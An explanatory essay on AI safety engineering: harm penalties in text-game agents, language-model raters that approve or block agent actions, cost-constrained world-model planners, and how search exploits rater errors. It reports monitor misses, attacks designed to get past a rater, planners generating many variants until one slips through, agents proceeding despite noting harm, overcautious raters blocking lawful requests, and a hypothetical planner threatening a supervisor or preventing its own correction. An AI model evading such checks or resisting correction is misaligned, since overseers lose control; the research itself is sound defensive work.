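$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{RL}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a).$$

P_RL is the trained agent's probability of choosing action a. P_attribute comes from a classifier for one kind of violation, such as killing, and is highest for the action least likely to involve it. The weight α runs from 0 (the agent alone) to 1 (the classifier alone).

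Mixing works differently from a penalty, as the shopkeeper example shows. Suppose the classifier gives stealing a probability of 0.5%, asking 26.8% and waiting 72.7%. At α = 0.5, the agent steals 37% of the time, asks 26% and waits 37%. It still steals often because the old policy keeps half the weight, and it now waits often because the classifier gives the most innocuous action the highest probability, even when a useful action is nearly as innocuous.

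In the results below, points are a percentage of those available. Violations are relative to an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 29.67 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.65 | 106 |
| Shaping after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Shaping after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Shaping after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
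| Random choice | 11.98 | 100 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience. At α = 0.5, their shaped agent does commit fewer total violations, by about 6 points, but it also scores 12 points lower and commits as many violations as an agent that picks at random. At α = 0.2, it commits as many violations as the artificial conscience and scores far fewer points. On these figures, the artificial conscience is the better choice for a designer who is able to retrain.

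Another of their experiments suggests that the classifier's judgments explain little of the fall from 162. When they reversed the classifier to steer the reward-trained agent *towards* violations, total violations still fell, to 108 at α = 0.2 and 110 at α = 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reducing the influence of a policy that had learned to break rules for points, whichever way the classifier steers the agent.

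The method does better when it targets one kind of violation. At α = 0.8, agents steered away from killing scored 74 on killing, while agents steered towards it scored 144. At α = 0.5, steering away from deception lowered the deception score to 79, compared with 98 for the artificial conscience. However, each figure comes from an agent steered on only that violation, so no single agent achieved both low scores. Reducing one kind of violation can also increase another, because lying is often the alternative to killing in the games.

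The classifiers caught an average of 89.6% of the violations they were meant to detect (their *recall*), but they also raised many false alarms. The killing classifier had a recall of 94%, but its other published scores imply that only about one in nine of the choices it flagged was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because excess caution does little damage in a game. But the firm would soon switch off an agent that refused eight legitimate deletions for every dangerous one.

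Shaping after training needs no access to the original training process, so it is easy to add and to abuse. When the researchers steered agents that already had the artificial conscience towards killing, the agents' killing score rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the agent trained only on reward.

### Language models as raters of proposed actions

Many developers now place a language model between an agent and the computer it controls. This rater reads each proposed action and some of what led up to it, then approves or blocks the action. A block acts like an infinite λ, since no task score can outweigh it.

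Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a rater for the company's programming agent. A fast filter checks each risky command and is instructed to err towards blocking. Only the commands it flags go to a second stage, which reasons about them at length. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 8.5% for the filter alone. But the full system also missed more of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, 17% compared with 6.6%.

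In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the rater identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the rater's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The rater doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could persuade it to approve a bad command. It doesn't receive the results of earlier commands either, because an attacker could plant instructions there. Anthropic found that adding both made the rater worse at catching overstepping. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the rater cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

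A rater that misses one dangerous action in six may still do better than a distracted person. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each person's series of approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the rater blocked 89%. The testers got worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, designed attacks to get past the rater. The rater missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

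All these rates are for actions that an agent or a tester happened to propose. A planner that searches for high scores would encounter the rater's mistakes more often.

Other raters balance misses against false alarms very differently. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured four openly available raters separately on safe and unsafe actions.

| Rater | Safe actions cleared | Unsafe actions caught |
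|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 26.5% | 98.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 42.3% | 96.4% |
| TS-Guard | 94.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 98.9% | 22.2% |

AgentDoG would stop nearly every harmful plan and nearly three-quarters of the harmless ones. To get a better balance, Zheng and colleagues trained their own rater on pairs of action sequences that share a history, with one continuing safely and the other unsafely. They gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the rater was doing worse on. In two simulated settings where attackers plant instructions in an agent's data, the rater cut successful attacks by 77.3% and useful work by only 2.8 points. On a set of openly malicious tasks, it reduced the harm score from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Across all tests, 43.6% of its false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

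Such a rater has learned to treat the tool itself as dangerous, although the danger usually depends on the circumstances. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this by keeping the action fixed and changing only the evidence that someone had authorised it. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund while it has the authority to do so, but not after that authority is withdrawn. Two of the eight raters judged all 160 cases correctly. Another, built to detect harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, presumably because a refund request contains nothing offensive.

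Adding a second rater can greatly increase wrongful refusals. On 1,215 requests from real access-control systems, the best rater wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Adding a second rater with a veto removed the one wrong approval but refused another 171 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent caution was malfunction. When asked for a structured answer, one small model failed to produce a readable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and each failure blocked the action as a refusal would.

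Harm that depends on the state of a particular computer is even harder to judge. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave raters a user's instruction, a screenshot and the agent's next action. One instruction was to clear the YouTube history from a browser, where the quick method of deleting all history would also destroy records the user wanted to keep. The best rater, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, correctly judged 79.9% of all actions but only 50% of those from tasks with traps of this kind.

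They then ran an agent on 45 such tasks. Without a rater, the agent finished the task but did damage along the way in 37.8% of runs. With Gemini checking every action, the figure was 33.3%. The rater made one harmful run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe. Its 79.9% accuracy on separate actions led to only two fewer harmful runs out of 45, though newer models may judge better.

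An agent can evidently recognise a harm without becoming less likely to cause it, which is a reason to have a separate rater with the power to block actions instead of relying on the agent's own judgement. In *SEAM* (2026), models that reasoned before answering said to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks when asked directly, and on only 9–15% of nearly identical harmless ones. When acting as agents, they often went ahead with the harmful tasks anyway. One noted that a booking was for an MRI scan, that the patient had a pacemaker and that this was dangerous, and then confirmed the booking. In 81–87% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent wrote down the problem and proceeded.

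### Harm that no single action shows

A sequence of harmless steps can add up to a harmful plan. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email. Each action is fine on its own, but together they can leak the passwords. A rater that scores each action in isolation, like the one in Jiminy Cricket, cannot detect this combined harm. *SABER* (2026) measured how often coding agents do harm through a series of individually plausible actions. The rate averaged 21.0% across models and reached 37.6% for the worst.

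Giving the rater the history helps. Anthropic's rater treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and when the agent writes a script and later runs it, the rater evaluates what the script does. But a rater with the history can still fail to connect the steps. Zheng and colleagues' rater could see the history, and 17.5% of its misses were harms that built up over several steps.

Harm by omission is a different problem, because there may be no action to penalise. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate their Jiminy Cricket games with a scene in which the agent can help a victim, fail to help, steal from the victim or destroy evidence, and earns no points for any of these. If the agent leaves, the classifier receives something like "I go north." and does not flag it. The firm's agent might likewise discover that a backup disk is failing and tell nobody. A penalty can even encourage such omissions,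 since classifiers rarely flag doing nothing. The obvious remedy is to add points for helping. The games do label good deeds, but the penalty formula has no term for them.

Some harm also doesn't appear in the record of an agent's actions, only in what those actions changed. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026) compared ways of detecting harm after an agent has finished. In two simulated environments, a language model that read only the agent's actions and messages found 53% of confirmed harms. Adding the verdicts of a second model, which inspected the resulting files and records, raised this to 94%. Giving one model both kinds of evidence worked less well than combining the two models' separate verdicts. A rater that must decide before an action runs has no resulting state to inspect, so it would need a prediction of that state, which a world model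 provides.

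## Harm costs in planners that predict with a world model

A planner with a world model can judge a plan by its predicted results, whereas the agents in the text games could rate only the wording of a command. The planner can add up the harm it expects along the way, just as it adds up reward. Robotics researchers call each unit of harm a *cost*.

### Two totals for each plan

The series of states that a world model predicts for a plan is an *imagined trajectory*. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, extend TD-MPC2 so that each trajectory gets two totals. One is the ordinary task score, and the other adds up the predicted costs in the same way:

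$$J_c=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma_c^{\,k}\,\hat c_k+\gamma_c^{\,H}\,\hat V_c(s_H).$$

Here ĉ_k is the cost predicted at step k, γ_c discounts later costs, and V̂_c is a *cost critic*, a learned forecast of the harm after the plan ends. The critic learns like a value function, from the costs the agent actually incurs.

Deleting the firm's backups does no damage until a disk fails months later. That is long after the last step the planner predicts, so only the cost critic can count the damage against the plan. Better predictions do not replace the critic. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) tested a planner with a perfect simulator but no cost critic, and the planner still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles.

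### A weight, a limit or a veto

Designers can combine the two totals in three ways. A *weighted cost* subtracts λ times the cost from the task score, as in the computing-bill example. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. A *veto* discards every plan whose predicted harm exceeds a threshold, regardless of its task score.

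Suppose the price of storage rises, so that Plan B, deleting the unopened backups, is worth 20 points instead of 9. Its probability of harm is still 0.8. Plan A, deleting idle test servers, is still worth 6 points with no harm.

| Method | Choice when B is worth 9 | Choice when B is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost, λ = 10 | A (6 against 1) | B (12 against 6) |
| Limit of 0.1 on average harm | B one time in eight, otherwise A | B one time in eight, otherwise A |
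| Veto above a harm probability of 0.1 | A | A |

With a weighted cost, the agent will choose a harmful plan if the reward is large enough. The limit can't be outweighed by reward, but it applies to the average over many decisions, so the agent can still choose a harmful plan some of the time. Choosing B one time in eight produces an average harm of 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1, which is exactly what the limit permits. That may be acceptable when the harm is scratches on a warehouse robot, but a firm with only one set of backups needs the veto.

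The usual way to enforce a limit is to let training set the weight. Huang and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J^{R}(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J^{C}(\pi)-d\big),$$

where π is the agent's policy, and J^R and J^C are its expected reward and cost. Here λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. It rises while the agent's costs exceed the limit and falls while they are below it. In the example it settles where A and B tie, which is 3.75 when B is worth 9 and 17.5 when B is worth 20.

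The multiplier rises only after the agent has done harm. Suppose it is 3.75 when the price changes, and grows after each decision by the average cost minus the limit. Each choice of B adds 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the agent would choose B 20 times before the multiplier passed 17.5, causing about 16 harmful deletions. An inaccurate cost critic weakens the limit further. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods may then keep to a budget only on average.

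A veto has a different weakness. It treats a plan just below the threshold as harmless. If B's estimated probability of harm were 0.09, B would pass and win with either penalty weight. Some planners therefore apply a limit first and then subtract a weighted harm penalty from the score of each plan that passes.

### SafeDreamer

At each step, the planner in one version of SafeDreamer simulates 500 random action sequences, each 15 steps long, and in some set-ups adds a few from a policy trained only on reward. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a whole episode and keeps the sequences whose scaled cost is below the limit. If enough pass, it ranks them by reward minus the weighted cost; otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by cost alone, lowest first. It then fits the next batch to the top-ranked sequences and repeats this for six rounds.

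If every option is harmful, SafeDreamer's planner searches for the least harmful one. This fallback avoids a fault in the Jiminy Cricket penalty, which left the order of actions unchanged when the classifier flagged all of them.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robot earns reward for reaching a series of targets, pushing a box to them or pressing the right buttons. It incurs costs for entering marked danger zones, touching pillars, disturbing vases or hitting moving objects. On five tasks with camera input, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as an earlier safe agent, LAMBDA, and incurred 94.3% less cost.

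SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, which has no cost term. In a racing game that adds 1 point of cost for each step with a skidding wheel, DreamerV3 earned 775 points of reward and incurred 580 of cost per episode, while SafeDreamer earned 763 and incurred 0.04. On a track with barriers, SafeDreamer reduced cost from 56.4 to 0.43 but lost a larger share of the reward, which fell from 32.2 to 25.3.

These figures come from a version that uses the world model during training, to practise in imagined episodes, and then acts from the resulting policy without searching. This is faster, and in the box-pushing task it found that it could wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, a trick the searching versions had difficulty finding. A searching version earned more reward among moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict where they would go.

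### SPOWL, a successor

Latyshev and colleagues' system, SPOWL, combines a cautious policy with a planner meant to improve on it. The planner simulates plans that follow the policy and averages their predicted reward and cost. A new plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high as that average and its predicted cost is no higher. The agent then takes the plan's first action instead of the policy's choice only if the critics rate it at least as good on both reward and cost. More than 60% of actions came from the planner.

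The limit therefore changes as the agent learns, which solved a problem with fixed limits. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the cost critic predicts high costs for almost every plan. With a low fixed limit, the agent rejected nearly every plan and learned almost nothing, but raising the limit sharply increased violations. Leaving out the critic and counting only the costs within the plan did not help much, because SPOWL plans three steps ahead and a limit of one violation per plan could allow about 70 in a 200-step episode.

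The table gives average reward and cost per episode after 5 million training steps. Point is a simple robot that moves on a flat surface, Car has wheels, and Doggo and Ant have legs.

| Task | TD-MPC2, no harm term (reward / cost) | SafeDreamer (reward / cost) | SPOWL (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach targets | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point, reach targets, more obstacles | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
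| Point, push a box | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 |
| Point, press buttons | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |
| Car, reach targets | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Doggo, reach targets | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |
| Ant, reach targets | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

SPOWL cut TD-MPC2's harm cost by about 95% or more in every task. It kept 98% of TD-MPC2's reward in the first task but only 30% in the button task, where the hazards move. The comparison probably understates SafeDreamer's performance. SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward on the first task when Huang and colleagues tested it with camera images. Latyshev and colleagues used position and distance readings instead, and SafeDreamer could not start collecting data in the Ant task because some episodes were too short for it.

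These are the best results here for a planner with a harm rating, but SPOWL caused a lot of simulated harm while learning that rating. In the first task, its cost averaged 0.0133 per step over all of training, or about 66,500 points over 5 million steps. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge the early violations and explain that they are hard to avoid because a world model can learn to recognize danger only from data that include it. These violations do no damage in simulation, but a firm could not accept losing its backups thousands of times to train a cost critic.

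*SafeDojo* (2026) moves training into a world model that generates video, where a robot's control policy can cause collisions without breaking anything. It keeps separate estimates of reward and cost and balances them with a Lagrange multiplier. This protects the robot if the model predicts collisions correctly.

### When doing nothing is the best plan

A very large λ, which a designer might choose for fear of a disaster, also multiplies small estimates of harm, and learned estimates are rarely exactly zero. Suppose the rater gives Plan A a 2% chance of harm, in case an idle server turns out to be in use, and gives Plan C, renegotiating the contract, 1%. Plan B's score is back at 9 points.

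| Plan | λ = 10 | λ = 400 | λ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete idle test servers | 5.8 | −2 | −6 |
| B: delete unopened backups | 1 | −311 | −471 |
| C: renegotiate the contract | 4.9 | 1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 400 the agent gives up a good plan for a slightly safer one, and at λ = 600 it stops working. The larger weights have no benefit here because λ = 10 already keeps the backups safe.

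A cost limit of zero can keep a planner from learning its task. Huang and colleagues found that their learned models forecast a small positive cost even when the agent was completely safe, so a planner with a zero limit could reject every trajectory. They set the limit at 2 for the camera tasks. Results also depend on how the agent combines several cost forecasts. Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL's critics on the average of its five forecasts, because using the highest overestimated costs and made the solutions worse, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations.

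Tightening a cost limit doesn't reliably make an agent safer. Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, a method without a world model, with limits of 25 and 2. The stricter limit led to more violations in three of the seven tasks, although the results varied a lot between runs. In the Doggo task, the agent trained with the stricter limit had no violations but also earned no reward, and the same was true of two other methods.

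Those three agents would rank as perfectly safe if judged only by their violations, because each benchmark episode starts in a safe place and a robot that never moves incurs no harm cost. Outside the benchmark, inactivity can do harm, as when a car stops on a motorway or an agent ignores a failing disk. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends evaluations that can reveal whether an apparent improvement depends on frequent safe stops. Some stopping is sensible. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer learned to pause when traffic ahead was dense and move on when it cleared. It reached its destination in all 10 test drives, though these used the same road as its training.

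### LeCun's cost module and guardrails

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed planning of this kind as the basis for much more general AI. The agent described by LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, has a *cost module* that measures its "discomfort". One part, the *intrinsic cost*, is hard-wired, and no training can change it. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, it covers immediate discomforts such as damage to the agent or the violation of built-in rules. The other part is a trainable critic that forecasts future intrinsic cost. The planner searches for the actions that minimise the sum of the two over the imagined states:

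$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t}\big[\mathrm{IC}(s_t)+\mathrm{TC}(s_t)\big],$$

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC the trainable one. This is a weighted cost, with the task and the harm in one total, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a built-in rule unless the rule's cost is enormous.

Search is slow, so the agent also trains a faster policy to copy the plans it finds. In slides from April 2022, LeCun (2022) showed this policy acting without search. The policy would have learned from plans that scored well on the cost module, but in this mode the agent would not check a new action against the module before carrying it out.

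LeCun later separated safety from the task. In his *objective-driven AI*, the agent searches for actions that complete a task while satisfying *guardrail objectives*. LeCun (2024) described the aim as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun (2026) again presented guardrails as the part that implements safety constraints. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes a LinkedIn post whose examples of guardrails include subservience to humans, empathy and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

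The advantage of this design over a language model is that the objective is explicit when the agent decides. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, points out that designers can therefore add a term for harm without retraining the agent. It also notes that the search tends to favor plans whose outcomes the world model predicts wrongly.

Neither LeCun nor AMI Labs, the company he co-founded, appears to have published a test of a guardrail. The company says its world models will let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails", but gives no design or result. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, has no harm term in its planning score. Such simple scores are still common. *GURU* (2026), which proposes AI for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, reports that recent research on world models found planning with a simple cost to be the most robust default.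 For these safety-critical uses, it adds a separate check that can stop the system from acting in unfamiliar situations.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) comes closest to a working guardrail for this architecture. JEPA is LeCun's method of predicting an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel. The shield leaves a trained JEPA model unchanged and adds two components, one that converts its predictions into the robot's motion and one that locates the unsafe area. It can then give a probability that the robot will stay out of that area. This guarantee assumes that a safe fallback exists at the start and that new situations resemble those used to calibrate the system. It covers only the end of each block of actions, not the moments in between. The method also doesn't provide a guardrail for empathy, which can't be marked as an area on a map.

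### Whether anyone can write the cost

Steven Byrnes's main objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is that the design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem centred on the intrinsic cost. Somebody has to write that cost as code, and the planner will minimise it as written, even if its author meant something else. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write a cost function for the real world that would lead a capable agent to do good by ruthlessly minimising it.

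One of his examples is a program that researchers evolved to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It learned to request moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, and won by default. A planner could similarly exploit a cost meant to enforce "subservience to humans". If the code measures subservience by how often a supervisor presses an approval button, the planner could lower the cost by threatening the supervisor. The low-level rules are easier to write, but each covers only a danger that somebody thought of.

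Hard-wiring doesn't solve this, since it preserves bad rules as well as good ones. It also protects only half of the module, because the critic still has to learn. If the agent has never broken a rule, the critic has no examples to learn from and may predict no cost for breaking it. The planner would then detect a violation only if it fell within the few steps that the planner simulates.

LeCun answers that engineers will make AI safe as they made aircraft safe. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports this comparison from one of his talks, along with his view that built-in guardrails will make future systems safe by construction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about incidents that included OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said the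 agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

Better sandboxes would probably have prevented those incidents. But the incidents also show the problem that worries Byrnes, in which an agent does what it was asked and causes harm that nobody told it to avoid. Their disagreement is largely about whether accidents small enough to learn from will reveal the missing rules. Aircraft designers could study each crash and fix the cause. Byrnes agrees that programmers can patch an agent in the same way while it is weak, but expects this to fail once the agent can foresee the correction and prevent it.

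A planner can also learn the cost from people instead of using a hard-wired one. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, ReQueST, that trains a world model on past behaviour, uses it to generate imagined episodes, and learns a reward function from people's feedback on them. Because people can rate imagined crashes as bad, this method avoids the thousands of real violations that SPOWL would need. However, the learned cost may be wrong about any plan unlike those that people saw.

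## How search finds the errors in a rating

A rater that is accurate for most plans can still lead a planner to a bad one, because the planner picks whichever plan scores best. A plan can score well because it is good or because the rater overrates it, and a longer search finds more plans of both kinds. An *adversarial plan* is one that scores well because of an error in the rater or the world model. Some planning agents are designed to seek the highest rating, and these tend to find adversarial plans even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

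### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that each candidate has a true value V, that the rater makes an error X, and that the planner sees only the rating U = V + X. Let V and X be independent draws from bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected true value of a plan with rating u is then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u=\frac{u}{2},$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of value and error. As these are equal, half of any high rating is error on average.

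The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. Ratings spread √2 times as widely as true values, so the highest rating among 1,000 plans averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. The true value of that plan averages 2.29. A perfect rater would have picked a plan worth 3.24 on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and pointed out that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased. The rater's errors average zero over all 1,000 candidates, but they are positive on average for the candidates that win. Even with only three equally good options, if each estimate has an error of one standard deviation, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, it is 0.54 when the true values are one standard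 deviation apart (the original paper had 0.22) and 0.07 when they are three apart.

Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with larger corrections for less reliable estimates. In the example above, this halves every rating. The same candidate still wins, because halving keeps the order, but the planner no longer overrates it. That matters when the alternative is to do nothing. A plan with a rating of 4.58 and a known cost of 3 seems worth carrying out until the correction lowers its rating to 2.29.

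Shrinking can also change the winner if the rater is more reliable about some plans than others. If a familiar plan has a rating of 4 and an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan has a rating of 6 and an error variance of 4, their corrected ratings are 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 and 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2, so the familiar plan wins. The strange plan's error variance is hard to know, because designers have the least evidence about how wrong a rater is on the plans where the correction matters most.

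### Rare, large errors

When rating errors follow a bell curve, searching more plans still leads the planner to a better one, even though the chosen plan's rating exceeds its true value by a wider margin. This stops being true if the rater occasionally makes an enormous error. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its rating.

| Candidates | True value of the winner, bell-curve errors only | True value of the winner, with the rare fault |
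|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A set of 100 candidate plans usually contains no faulty ratings, but a set of 10,000 contains about ten. The search then picks the most overrated plan, whatever its merits, and does no better than choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They consider plans whose rating exceeds a threshold t and ask what happens to their true value as t rises. If value and error are independent, the error has a sufficiently *light tail* (large errors become rare very fast, as in a bell curve) and value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit. If the error has a *heavy tail* and the tail of the value is sufficiently lighter, then

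$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V],$$

which is the value of an average plan before any selection.

If a plan's true value and the error in its rating both follow bell curves, a rating of 10 is far more likely to come from 5 points of each than from 10 of one and 0 of the other, because each further point is harder to get than the last. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme rating is most likely due to one extreme error.

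Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which rate language models' answers, to find out which case applies in practice. The ratings mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they don't show that selection is safe, because the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true value.

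Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a rater's errors depend on a plan's true value. The rater is exact about very good and very bad plans but noisy about ordinary ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Its errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Yet almost every plan with an extreme rating is an ordinary plan with a large error, so the average true value of the selected plans never exceeds 1, however high the threshold. They think some kind of dependence explains why earlier researchers saw true quality fall when they optimised hard against reward models whose tails seem light.

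### Twenty versions of Plan B

Many harm raters give a verdict instead of a number. Suppose the firm's rater blocks 90% of harmful plans and misses the other 10%. The planner comes up with 20 versions of Plan B, which delete the unopened backups in different orders, with different scripts or under different descriptions. If the rater's misses are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is

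$$1-0.9^{20}=0.88.$$

That version still scores 9 on the task, so it beats Plan A, which scores 6. A rater that catches 90% of harmful plans would fail to protect the backups about 90% of the time.

| Miss rate | 1 harmful candidate | 20 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |

The planners in this section sample 300 candidates in each of up to 30 rounds, for a maximum of 9,000. If all 9,000 were harmful, the rater would need a miss rate of about one in a million to keep the chance of missing even one at 1%.

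Independence is a strong assumption, though. Twenty scripts that delete the same folder have a lot in common, and a rater that catches one of them will probably catch the rest. If the rater always catches or misses all the versions, the chance that at least one passes stays at 10% no matter how many the planner tries. A rater that misses 19% of harmful plans in half of all situations and 1% in the other half falls between these extremes. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 58%.

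Correlation therefore lowers the risk in any one decision but makes the failures systematic. A rater that misses every version of Plan B will miss them again whenever the agent, or any copy of it, faces the same decision.

The planner can also do worse than the independent calculation suggests. If it generates its 20 versions in rounds, it models each new batch on versions that got slightly lower harm scores. The search therefore moves towards whatever lowers the score, which may be a change of wording. The calculation also assumes that the 10% miss rate applies to the plans the planner generates. A miss rate measured on plans that people wrote is a poor guide to the miss rate on plans that a search has selected for passing.

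### Longer planning, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner's search ends in an adversarial plan. They ran the usual planners on world models released by other researchers, and carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round of search. This shows whether the planner found a working plan and then replaced it with a worse one.

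In the Wall task, the agent has to get through a door from one room to another. The planner used the cross-entropy method with 300 action sequences per round, scoring each sequence by its predicted closeness to an image of the goal. The share of 148 problems that its current plan solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the plans' predicted closeness to the goal image kept improving.

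By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with the earlier successful one, the world model gave the failing plan the lower predicted cost.

The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving one. The model learned both and underestimated the effect of an action on position by half, but its ordinary validation error looked normal. The planner then found oversized actions that reached the goal in the model's predictions but left the agent on the wrong side of the wall in the simulator. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose to 0.82.

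Wall is an extreme case, but seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%. In the table, CEM is the cross-entropy method, and MPPI is a planner that shifts its distribution by weighting the candidates, much as TD-MPC2 does. The last column gives the results with a remedy that Tian and colleagues call the round-trip check.

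| World model and task | Planner | Solved, then lost | Final success | Final success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

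### Why the model could not recognise the bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested whether an agent could screen out bad plans by discarding those whose predicted futures look strange, and the tests they tried worked poorly. They used plans for problems that the planner had already solved once, and measured how well each test separated the plans that still worked from those that had stopped working, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The distance between the predicted end and the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube. The best of the other tests of the predictions scored 0.63.

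These tests fail because they examine the predicted future, which the planner has already optimised to look like success. A bad plan's predicted future therefore looks as realistic as a good plan's. If anything about a bad plan is unusual, it is the actions. Limiting every action to the range in the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52 but slightly lowered it on Cube, where few actions had left the range. On Cube, the planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

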